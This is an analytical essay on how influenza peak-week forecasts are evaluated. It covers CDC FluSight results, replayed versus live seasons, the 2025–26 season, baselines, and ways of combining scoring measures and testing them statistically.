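Shaman's team at Columbia won the $75,000 prize. Under this rubric, a team could win without having the best forecasts of the peak week, so the prize is weak evidence about how well the Columbia method predicted timing. Teams could also change their methods during the contest if they explained the changes. A replay that applies one fixed method from October to April does not reproduce those changes.

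### Peak-week forecasts in 2015–16

By 2015–16, CDC had replaced the judges with a numerical score and required probabilities instead of single-week predictions. Eleven teams submitted 14 models, and no team listed Google Flu Trends as a data source.

*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports each model's skill under the multibin score, which CDC had adopted partly to reduce the effect of data revisions.

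| Forecast | Skill for the national peak week |
|---|---|
| Best model | 0.204 |
| Average of all submitted models | 0.134 |
| Historical average | 0.054 |
| Median model | 0.030 |

These numbers are low, given that a forecaster who gave the same probability to each of the 33 weeks from week 40 to week 20 would have had a skill of 3/33, or 0.09. Only four of the 14 models beat that, and only six beat the historical average. The season peaked in week 10, in March, which explains why past seasons were a poor guide. Across the ten regions, the median model's skill for the peak week ranged from 0.006 to 0.14.

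Three of the models combined SIRS-like equations with ensemble filters, much as the replay studies did. Their skill was 0.003, 0.015 and 0.031, all below the historical average. Statistical models that did not simulate infection forecast the peak week significantly better than models that did.

The filters could have scored this low and still often found the peak. Suppose a model gives the right three weeks a probability of 60% in 15 of the 25 weeks that CDC scored, and no probability in the other ten. With the cut-off at −10, its average score is −4.3 and its skill is 0.013, even though its hit rate could be 60%. Low skill shows that a model was sometimes confidently wrong, which a hit rate would not reveal.

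Late entries also lowered the scores, because CDC scored each missing forecast as −10. One model entered in week 4, after 14 of the 25 scored weeks. Even perfect forecasts from then on would have left it with an average score of −5.6 and a skill of 0.004. Four of the 14 models started late, so the median partly reflects how reliably teams submitted forecasts.

Forecasts improved after the peak much as they had in the replays. No model in week 6 gave week 10 more than a 50% chance of being the peak, but 36% of the models did in week 10. The simple average of all the models was more reliable than most of the individual models, as it was for every national quantity in the exercise.

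Models did better in the seven-season assessment, where more than half consistently beat a baseline built from past seasons at forecasting when the peak would come. One unusual season affects a seven-season average less, and the models came from experienced groups. The forecasts were also replays, some of them on revised data. Because of all these differences, the gap between the two studies cannot show how much harder it is to forecast live.

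### The same ensemble in replays and in a live season

The FluSight Network provides a more direct comparison because its members chose an ensemble using the seven replayed seasons and then submitted it live in 2017–18. They specified five ways of combining 21 models in advance, tested them on each season with weights estimated from the other six, and picked the one with the highest average skill.

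That ensemble's skill was 0.406 in the replays and 0.337 in the live season, about 17% lower. These figures average over all seven forecast quantities, including short-term ILI, so they do not show how much skill fell for the peak week alone.

The unusual season may explain much of the drop. The national ILI peak was one of the three highest since 1997, and the peaks in the New York region and the southeastern states were more than 20% above any earlier ones there. To separate the effects of the season from those of live data, the Network would have had to replay 2017–18 on final data and compare the result with the live result of 0.337.

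The chosen ensemble's ranking held up better in the live season than its score did. It beat all 21 of its component models, as it had in the replays, and beat CDC's simple average of all submitted models by 0.337 to 0.321. This is good evidence that replays can help forecasters choose between methods, even if they overstate how accurate the chosen method will be. The evidence is much weaker when methods have similar replay scores. Another ensemble came a close second in the replays, with a skill of 0.404, so luck could easily have decided which of the two the Network submitted.

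The peak forecasts also show how replayed seasons can mislead. Four to six weeks before the peak, the ensemble gave an average probability of only 5–6% to the range around the observed peak intensity, less than in earlier seasons. From the peak week onward, it gave that range more than 70%. Its probabilities for the peak had generally been too spread out in the replays, but they appeared too narrow in the live season. Making the forecasts more confident in response to the replays would therefore have made the live ones worse.

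In the region made up of Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, the accuracy of forecasts of the peak week fell sharply just after the peak, because the figures for influenza-like illness (ILI) around that time were revised. A replay using the final figures would not have shown this drop. In more than half the regions, average skill for the peak week stayed above 0.75 in every week after the peak.

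The one competitor that beat the ensemble that year combined the judgments of human forecasters. Researchers cannot fairly replay that kind of forecast, because people may remember how a past season ended. Live exercises are the only good way to compare human judgment with computer models.

### The move to hospital admissions

CDC did not run the exercise in 2020–21, when there was little influenza. When the exercise resumed in 2021–22, teams forecast laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions instead of ILI. COVID-19 can also cause fever and a cough, so a rise in ILI had become a less reliable sign of influenza.

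Switching the forecast target from influenza-like illness (ILI) to hospital admissions gave health officials a more useful number, but forecasters could learn less from replaying past seasons because the national record of admissions was only a few years old. ILI data went back to 1997, and a team could still train a model on them, but the two measures may peak in different weeks and rise at different speeds.

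The change also seems to have affected which methods did best. Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally outperformed simulation and machine-learning models in the ILI seasons, but they found no consistent difference in the more recent hospital seasons. A team choosing a method for hospital forecasts therefore has little reason to prefer a type of model just because it did well in replayed ILI seasons. CDC's ensemble was among the top performers across the decade.

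### The 2025–26 season

National flu hospital admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27, 2025, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). CDC first published that season's forecasts on December 12, so the public had at most about two weeks' notice of the peak.

Those early forecasts were far too low. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025), the ensemble forecast was 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending December 27. The actual number was about 50% above the top of that range. A hospital using this forecast could have correctly expected admissions to rise but would have prepared for too few patients.

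The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increases in late December and the decreases in mid-January. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) carried a warning that accuracy had declined while admissions were rising and that readers should treat the forecasts with greater caution.

The peak was also hard to recognize after it had happened. Benadjaoud (2026), in *Flu activity in US could continue to rise for weeks*, reported that on January 6, ten days after the peak week ended, a leading CDC influenza epidemiologist said activity could keep increasing over the next few weeks. This was a reasonable reading of the published data, because the national admissions count for the first week after the peak did not come out until the January 7 update.

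Despite these misses, the ensemble ranked 7th of the 39 models that CDC evaluated and was one of 12 that consistently beat a baseline in every place. The baseline assumes that admissions will stay at the previous week's level. A forecast can beat it on average over a season and still perform poorly in the weeks around the peak, when the number of admissions matters most.

The ranking excludes 14 of the 53 models because they submitted less than 75% of the required forecasts. Six models ranked above the ensemble, but an official choosing a forecast in November could not have known which six. The ensemble's steady results over many seasons are a better reason to use it than its rank in any one year.

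CDC compared the models mainly on weekly admissions, using the relative weighted interval score, so the rank does not measure how well they predicted the peak week. Its headline results include no hit rate or log score for the optional peak-week forecasts. Missing the rise does not show that a team got the peak week wrong, since it could have underestimated admissions in late December and still predicted the right peak week.

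Revisions raised the recorded height of the 2025-2026 flu season's peak but apparently didn't change its timing. *US FluView Weekly Surveillance Flu Report 2025-2026 Season*, a repost of CDC's weekly summaries, gives an early figure of 12.6 hospitalizations per 100,000 people in week 52. This rate comes from a network of selected hospitals, not the national count of admissions. By May, CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* put the rate for the same week at 13.3. Late reports probably account for the increase of about 6%.

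### Was "the week of January 4" a hit?

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought influenza, COVID-19 and RSV were each most likely to peak in the week of January 4. Whether the influenza forecast was within one week of the actual peak depends on how the evaluator dates the week.

Epidemic week 1 of 2026 began on Sunday, January 4. The observed peak was in week 52 of 2025, which was two weeks earlier because 2025 had 53 epidemic weeks.

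| Epidemic week | Dates | Distance from the influenza peak |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | December 21–27 | peak week |
| 53 | December 28–January 3 | 1 week |
| 1 | January 4–10 | 2 weeks |

If "the week of January 4" means the week that started then, the forecast was two weeks late and counts as a miss. If it means the week ending around that date, that week is week 53 and the forecast counts as a hit. An evaluator who forgot about week 53 would also record a hit, but by mistake.

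This confusion can easily occur. CDC dates the season's COVID-19 peak to the week ending January 3 in one passage and the week ending January 4 in another. Epidemic weeks end on Saturdays, and January 4 was not a Saturday that year. Evaluators can avoid the confusion by recording the first and last day of every forecast week.

Whether a forecast is correct also depends on which diseases are counted. Combined hospitalizations for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV peaked in the week ending January 3, one week after influenza alone. A forecast of the later week would have been right for the combined peak but wrong for influenza.

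An interval can raise the same difficulty. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025) gave January 10 as the median date for the influenza peak, with a 50% interval from December 27 to February 8. The peak falls just inside the interval if the evaluator dates it by the last day of the peak week, but six days outside if by the first day. In either case, the forecasters had given a peak that early roughly a one-in-four chance, which scoring the interval as a hit or a miss would not show.

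### Can a new tool identify peaks weeks earlier?

In October 2026, news reports said a new CDC website could identify peaks in respiratory outbreaks two to three weeks earlier for states and up to a week and a half earlier for local communities. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) attributed these figures to CDC but did not specify the "earlier approaches" used for comparison. Halliburton (2026) gave similar figures in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*.

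CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024, updated October 9, 2026) gives the probability that infections are growing now. R<sub>t</sub> is the average number of people whom each infectious person infects at a given time, so infections peak when it falls below 1. The tool can therefore help officials recognize that infections have peaked, but it does not forecast the week of a future peak.

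CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how the tool works:

1. The model takes daily emergency department visits and estimates how many recent visits hospitals have yet to report.
2. It projects visits over the next two weeks.
3. It shifts the visits back in time to when the patients probably caught the infection. For influenza, this is about five days on average.
4. It uses the resulting curve of infections to estimate R<sub>t</sub> and the probability that it is above 1.

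CDC labels infections "growing" when the probability of growth is above 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, and "not changing" from 25% to 75%. The two labels for decline mirror those for growth. Halliburton reported that in October 2026, Missouri as a whole had a growth probability for influenza of over 99%, while some counties in the middle of the state had 58% and the label "not changing". Neither probability gives a date for the peak.

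The model includes a short forecast, but CDC uses it to estimate current infections, many of which won't lead to emergency visits until days later. Recognizing a peak in infections could give a hospital a few days' warning of the peak in patients.

Such a tool could still help officials recognize a peak much sooner. Suppose infections in a state peak on December 21 and emergency visits peak five days later, in the week ending December 27. If CDC publishes hospital data every Wednesday, the first lower weekly count appears on January 7. An official who waits for that count learns of the peak 17 days after infections began to fall. If the tool changed to "likely declining" by December 28, the official would know ten days sooner. The gain could be larger where reports are slower, so a claim of two to three weeks is plausible if it refers to how much sooner officials recognize the peak.

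The published tests do not measure how many weeks earlier the tool identifies a peak, so they do not establish that figure. CDC compares the model's estimates of emergency visits with the final counts and checks whether it projected the right direction. The new model was at least as accurate as CDC's previous one at predicting visits one week ahead in 2024–25. CDC had already published state-level trends based on R<sub>t</sub> before the October launch, so the launch mainly added local detail, along with a new model.

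An earlier test in 2024 left the same gap in the evidence. Working with New Mexico's health department, CDC found that trend estimates from the previous model detected increases in COVID-19 before surveillance data did, according to CDC's *Partnership Spotlight*. For decreases, the estimates only confirmed that a fall in emergency visits reflected a real fall in infections. Identifying a peak early requires detecting the start of a decrease, and the test did not show that the estimates could do this before surveillance data.

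To test the claim for influenza, an evaluator would need the estimates exactly as CDC published them each week. They would then measure the days between a state's first "likely declining" label and the first published fall in admissions. They would also need to count false alarms, since a tool that showed a decline after every small dip would identify every peak early.

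## How should the measures be combined to compare models?

Few models lead on every measure, so anyone comparing them has to decide how to handle conflicting results. Shaman and colleagues faced this problem in their study of humidity. They combined four epidemic models with four filters, ran each of the 16 combinations with four treatments of humidity, and made 20 weekly forecasts for each of ten seasons in 95 cities, for a total of 1,216,000 forecasts. They then averaged the 16 combinations, which left four forecasts for each city and week, one for each treatment of humidity. They analyzed the forecasts that put the peak zero to eight weeks ahead.

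They reported hit rates for the peak week and peak intensity, ranked the absolute errors for both, and calculated RMS error over the first two and the first four weeks of each forecast. The table shows the average ranks. A treatment that was always best would average 1, and four equally good treatments would each average 2.5.

| Humidity data | Peak week | Peak intensity | RMS error, 2 weeks | RMS error, 4 weeks |
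|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.33 | 2.36 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Recorded up to the forecast week, then average | 2.34 | 2.32 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Recorded | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.54 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.69 | 2.64 |

The forecasts without humidity ranked last on all four measures, but first place depended on the measure. The top two treatments were statistically indistinguishable for the peak's timing and height, while average humidity gave a lower RMS error (p = 0.003).

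The measures also disagree at short lead times, which the overall ranks don't show. When the predicted peak was two to four weeks away, the forecasts without humidity often had the lowest RMS error. Yet at lead times of one to four weeks, including humidity made 3.8% more of the peak-week forecasts and 4.4% more of the intensity forecasts accurate. This is probably because the two weeks covered by the RMS error often end before the peak, so a model can follow the rise closely and still predict the wrong peak week.

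*Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* scored 21 methods on each target separately, using mean absolute error. The errors ranged from 1.8 to 3.5 weeks for the peak week and from 1.2 to 3.5 influenza patients per 100 visits for the height of the peak. Ensemble filters predicted timing best when the epidemic model included a delay between infection and becoming infectious. For height, the best methods used the ensemble Kalman filter, and the delay mattered less. Particle filters were the most accurate at predicting timing one to five weeks before the observed peak and among the least accurate after it.

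The researchers also ranked the 21 methods and a weighted combination of them, the superensemble, on every forecast. If all 22 were equally good, each would come first 4.5% of the time and in the bottom four 18% of the time. A statistical method that averages past epidemics gave the best forecast of the peak's height 17.1% of the time, but was in the bottom four 17.7% of the time. The superensemble came first less often, 10.8% of the time, but was in the bottom four less than 0.5% of the time. A health department that mainly wants to avoid bad forecasts would prefer the superensemble.

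### Four ways to reach a decision

An evaluator can report each measure separately, set a minimum standard on one measure and use another to rank the models that meet it, average the ranks, or calculate a weighted total. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the choice affects the comparison. It covers forecasts issued up to the peak, and lower numbers are better in every column.

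| Model | Error in peak week (weeks) | RMS error (percentage points) | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| B | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| C | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Baseline | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Model A is best on timing, model B on RMS error and model C on probabilities. Reporting the measures separately keeps all this information but leaves the reader to choose among the models.

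A minimum standard suits a user who has one firm requirement. If a model must have a timing error at least 15% below the baseline's, A and C qualify, and C wins because its probabilities score better. If the requirement is 25%, only A qualifies. The choice of threshold, which is often arbitrary, can therefore decide the winner.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids adding weeks to percentage points. C wins with an average rank of 1.67, ahead of A with 2.00 and B with 2.33. But ranks ignore the size of the differences, and the choice of measures implicitly sets how much each aspect of the forecast counts. If the evaluator adds the hit rate and the median error in weeks, and both rank the models in the same order as the mean error, timing counts three times and A wins with 1.6 to C's 1.8.

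The humidity study shows the same effect with real data. Averaging the two peak columns puts the mixed treatment just ahead, at 2.33 against 2.35, but averaging all four puts average humidity ahead, at 2.35 against 2.38.

Tabataba and colleagues recommend average ranks, which they call consensus rankings, but also recommend checking how the ranks vary. In New England, their version 5 had the best average rank for the timing of the peak. When they ranked the versions by forecast week, versions 4 and 6 led for the first eight weeks and version 1 for the next seven. Version 5 tied for first with two others, but only in the last eight weeks, so it would have been the wrong choice for early warning despite its average rank.

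### How weights change the winner

To compute a weighted total, the evaluator divides a model's result on each measure by the baseline's, multiplies each ratio by a weight and adds up the products. Model A's three ratios are 0.60, 0.95 and 0.85.

| Weights for timing, RMS error and probabilities | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | C |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.78 | A |
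| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |

The mix of forecast weeks can also change which model ranks first, as it did for hit rates. Suppose B is very good at recognizing that a peak has passed, and the equal-weight totals for forecasts made after the peak are 0.72 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.62 for C. B then ranks first once about a fifth of the forecasts come after the peak, although it was the worst of the three before the peak, when a warning would have been useful.

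Weights set how much of one kind of accuracy is worth giving up for another. With equal weights, reducing the timing error by 0.3 weeks counts as much as reducing the RMS error by 0.2 percentage points, since each is a tenth of the baseline's error. A hospital that has to book temporary nurses for a fixed two weeks might give timing far more weight, while one that can call in staff at a day's notice might care mainly about next week's numbers. A total without a stated purpose still depends on such a judgement, but readers can't tell whose needs it reflects. CDC at least published the weights in its 2013–14 rubric, though some of the marks were for methodology.

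Someone assembling an ensemble needs models that improve the combined forecast. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that organizers should publish how much each model improves the ensemble, as well as how accurate it is alone. Suppose an ensemble predicts the peak two weeks too late, one new model predicts it one week too late, and another predicts it two weeks too early. Averaging the ensemble's prediction with the late model's leaves an error of 1.5 weeks, while averaging it with the early model's removes the error. The less accurate model is the better addition if its errors usually run in the opposite direction to the ensemble's.

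### Scoring a forecast by the shortages it would cause

Gerding and colleagues score a forecast for a specific purpose, which is helping an official share out a fixed supply, such as ventilators. Their allocation score is the need left unmet when the official uses the forecast, minus the shortage that no allocation could have avoided. Zero is the best possible score.

With probability forecasts, the best plan is to divide the supply so that every place has the same forecast chance of having enough. For simpler arithmetic, suppose instead that an official divides 100 nurses between two cities in proportion to their forecast need.

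| | City A | City B | RMS error | Avoidable shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses needed | 60 | 40 | | |
| Forecast 1 | 30 | 20 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Forecast 2 | 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 10 |

The first forecast predicts only half the true need in each city but gets the proportions right, so the official sends 60 nurses to A and 40 to B. The second forecast's numbers are much closer to the true need, but it leaves A ten nurses short and gives B ten too many. Both forecasts would score zero with 200 nurses, because there would be enough for everyone, and with 50, because no nurse would be idle. The score distinguishes between forecasts best when supply is close to need.

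Gerding and colleagues applied this to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. For January 3, 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, the model with the second-best weighted interval score of the ten had the third-worst allocation score. Following its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. Over 13 weeks, a plan that allocated supplies in proportion to population had an average avoidable shortage of 464 units. The main ensemble did better, with an average of 389, but no individual model did.

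This is good evidence that a standard score can miss something an official needs, but the decision was hypothetical. The score also doesn't account for fairness and covers only one decision for one date. To value a forecast of the peak week, an evaluator would have to divide supplies between weeks as well as places.

### One headline score or several readable ones?

Reporting many measures gives modelers many chances to claim success. If three models are equally good and the evaluator uses three unrelated measures, each model has a 70% chance of coming first on at least one by luck. Choosing a single main score in advance prevents this. If the score is also proper, forecasters have no reason to report probabilities they don't believe, and Bracher and colleagues note that an average of proper scores over places and weeks is also proper. They also warn that scores tend to vary more for forecasts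 further ahead and can dominate the average, so evaluators should show the results for each horizon too.

The reply, also made in the dispute over the multibin score, is that officials need a number they can interpret. But a headline score can be the wrong one for the decision, as the allocation results show. Bracher and colleagues describe officials' preferences as a subject for further research.

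Organizers can satisfy both sides by using one proper score to choose models and reporting hit rates and errors in weeks to describe them. Lauer and colleagues recommend choosing the targets and measures before fitting any model, which prevents modelers from later picking the measure that makes their model look best.

### What counts as a fair baseline?

A baseline shows how much of a score comes from the model and how much from an easy target. Reich and colleagues compared 22 models with a forecast based only on past seasons. For forecasts of influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the models that beat this baseline had an average skill of 0.54 in New England and 0.24 in the region around Texas. The baseline scored 0.37 in New England and 0.12 in the Texas region, so these models doubled the baseline's skill in the Texas region but raised it by less than half in New England.

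A baseline for the peak week also has to suit the time of the forecast. Reich and colleagues' baseline made the same prediction all season. It is a reasonable test in November, when a fixed guess can already have a respectable hit rate, but it is very easy to beat in March, when forecasters can see which week has been highest so far. After the peak, a better baseline would predict that week. CDC's current baseline for weekly admissions can't be used for the peak week because it repeats the latest value for every future week, so its forecast has no peak.

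Sometimes forecasts can't be compared on equal terms. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared bets on the website Polymarket about US flu hospitalization rates in 2025–26 with FluSight forecasts. Market prices change continuously, while FluSight teams submit once a week. The researchers lined up the dates in a way that favored the markets, so the markets' poor results can't be due to an unfair test. They also reported three proper scores, because the markets gave probabilities for fixed ranges and the usual weighted interval score needs quantiles.

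### Half a million forecasts, seven seasons

Yang and colleagues' 565,500 forecasts covered only seven seasons, and many of the forecasts shared data because they came from repeated runs, successive weeks or cities in the same region. Even distant cities often have the same dominant strain and holidays.

A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the information. If the results for any two of n cities have a correlation of ρ, the cities are worth

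n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 115 cities are worth about five. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two.

Shaman and colleagues acknowledged this problem in the humidity study. They wrote that their 95 cities might not be independent tests, partly because one Google algorithm had produced all the illness estimates, so their p-values might overstate the certainty. Their test ranks the competing forecasts for each place and week and treats each set of ranks as independent evidence. *EpiCastBench* uses the same test on many epidemics. Its leading model changed with the forecast horizon, and the differences among the top group were not significant.

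Another common test, the Diebold–Mariano test, compares the errors of two methods over time and can allow for correlation between successive forecasts. According to Bracher and colleagues, it has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many places at once. Lauer and colleagues report that researchers in this field seldom run formal tests.

A simple alternative is to resample whole seasons:

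1. Draw seven seasons at random from the seven in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every city, week and run from each chosen season together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Yang and colleagues' errors of fit show what this does. Over all runs, the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter's average error was about 5 lower than the rank histogram filter's. (The possible mix-up of two columns in their table would change the first filter's name but not the calculation.)

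| Season | Adjustment filter | Rank histogram filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 163.3 | 193.6 | 30.3 |
| 2004–05 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 8.9 |
| 2005–06 | 94.7 | 86.9 | −7.9 |
| 2006–07 | 74.8 | 87.0 | 12.2 |
| 2007–08 | 128.4 | 147.8 | 19.4 |
| 2010–11 | 170.8 | 142.7 | −28.1 |
| 2011–12 | 82.5 | 94.7 | 12.2 |

Counting each season equally, the average difference is 6.7 in the adjustment filter's favor, and resampling seasons gives a range of roughly −7 to 19. The rank histogram filter does better in about one resample in six. Even this range is probably too narrow, because seven seasons are too few to capture how much seasons vary. If every run were an independent test, the published margins of error would put the difference between about 1 and 9, and the adjustment filter would be the clear winner.

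Larger differences can persist under resampling. The rank histogram filter fitted better than the basic particle filter in all seven seasons, so no resample of those seasons could reverse the result.

Counting the seasons in which a model beats the baseline is cruder but easy to read. In Reich and colleagues' study, 15 of the 22 models beat the baseline in at least six of seven seasons when forecasting one week ahead, and 7 did so when forecasting four weeks ahead. A model no better than the baseline would do this by luck about 6% of the time, so we would expect one or two of 22 such models to do it. The result for the group is convincing at both one and four weeks ahead, though any one of the 7 models that succeeded at four weeks might have been lucky.

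A single season is weak evidence for ranking models. Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023), in *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons*, followed 11 forecasting methods that teams submitted to FluSight in both 2021–22 and 2022–23. Some moved far up or down the ranking between seasons, while the FluSight ensemble stayed near the top. The two seasons were very different. In 2021–22, hospital admissions in some states did not peak until May.

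### A template for reporting results

The table shows how a report on an invented model might look after ten seasons. The baseline uses only the dates and sizes of earlier epidemics. Each range is for the model's result minus the baseline's and comes from resampling seasons.

| Measure | Model | Baseline | Seasons better | 95% range of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak within one week, 5–6 weeks before | 22% | 25% | 4 of 10 | −12 to 7 points |
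| Peak within one week, 3–4 weeks before | 38% | 25% | 7 of 10 | 2 to 23 points |
| Peak within one week, 1–2 weeks before | 51% | 25% | 9 of 10 | 15 to 36 points |
| Error in weeks, 5–6 weeks before | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4 of 10 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Error in weeks, 3–4 weeks before | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8 of 10 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Error in weeks, 1–2 weeks before | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10 of 10 | −1.9 to −0.9 |
| RMS error, 2 unseen weeks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8 of 10 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
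| RMS error, 4 unseen weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7 of 10 | −0.4 to 0.0 |
| Log score for peak week, up to the peak | −2.0 | −2.6 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

A hospital could see from this table that the model has no clear advantage over the calendar five or six weeks before the peak, but has a substantial one from about four weeks before. The log score is the main measure, and the other rows describe the model.

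The table measures lead times to the observed peak so that it compares the model and the baseline on the same set of forecasts. Measuring to the predicted peak can mean comparing them on different sets. In the humidity study, for example, few of the forecasts without humidity put the peak six or seven weeks ahead, so their hit rates at those lead times were unreliable. Officials would still need a second table grouped by predicted lead time. The report should also state which version of the surveillance data the model used, which seasons the modelers used to choose its settings, and how many forecasts were missing.

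Some of these choices are well supported by evidence. Several studies found that the best method changes as the peak approaches, which supports reporting results separately by lead time. Yang and colleagues found that the filters that fit the data best did not necessarily forecast best, which supports scoring models only on weeks they have not seen. Model rankings also shift from one season to the next, which supports treating the season as the unit of evidence. A mathematical proof supports using a proper score, although an improper one may do little harm in practice.

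Other choices are judgements. No experiment shows that one week is the right tolerance, that RMS error should cover two and four weeks, or that the log score is a better headline score than the ranked probability score. The order of the rows is also a judgement about what hospitals need. Evidence on that point is scarce. Gerding and colleagues found no explicit link, in the applied studies they cited, between how researchers scored a forecast and how anyone used it.
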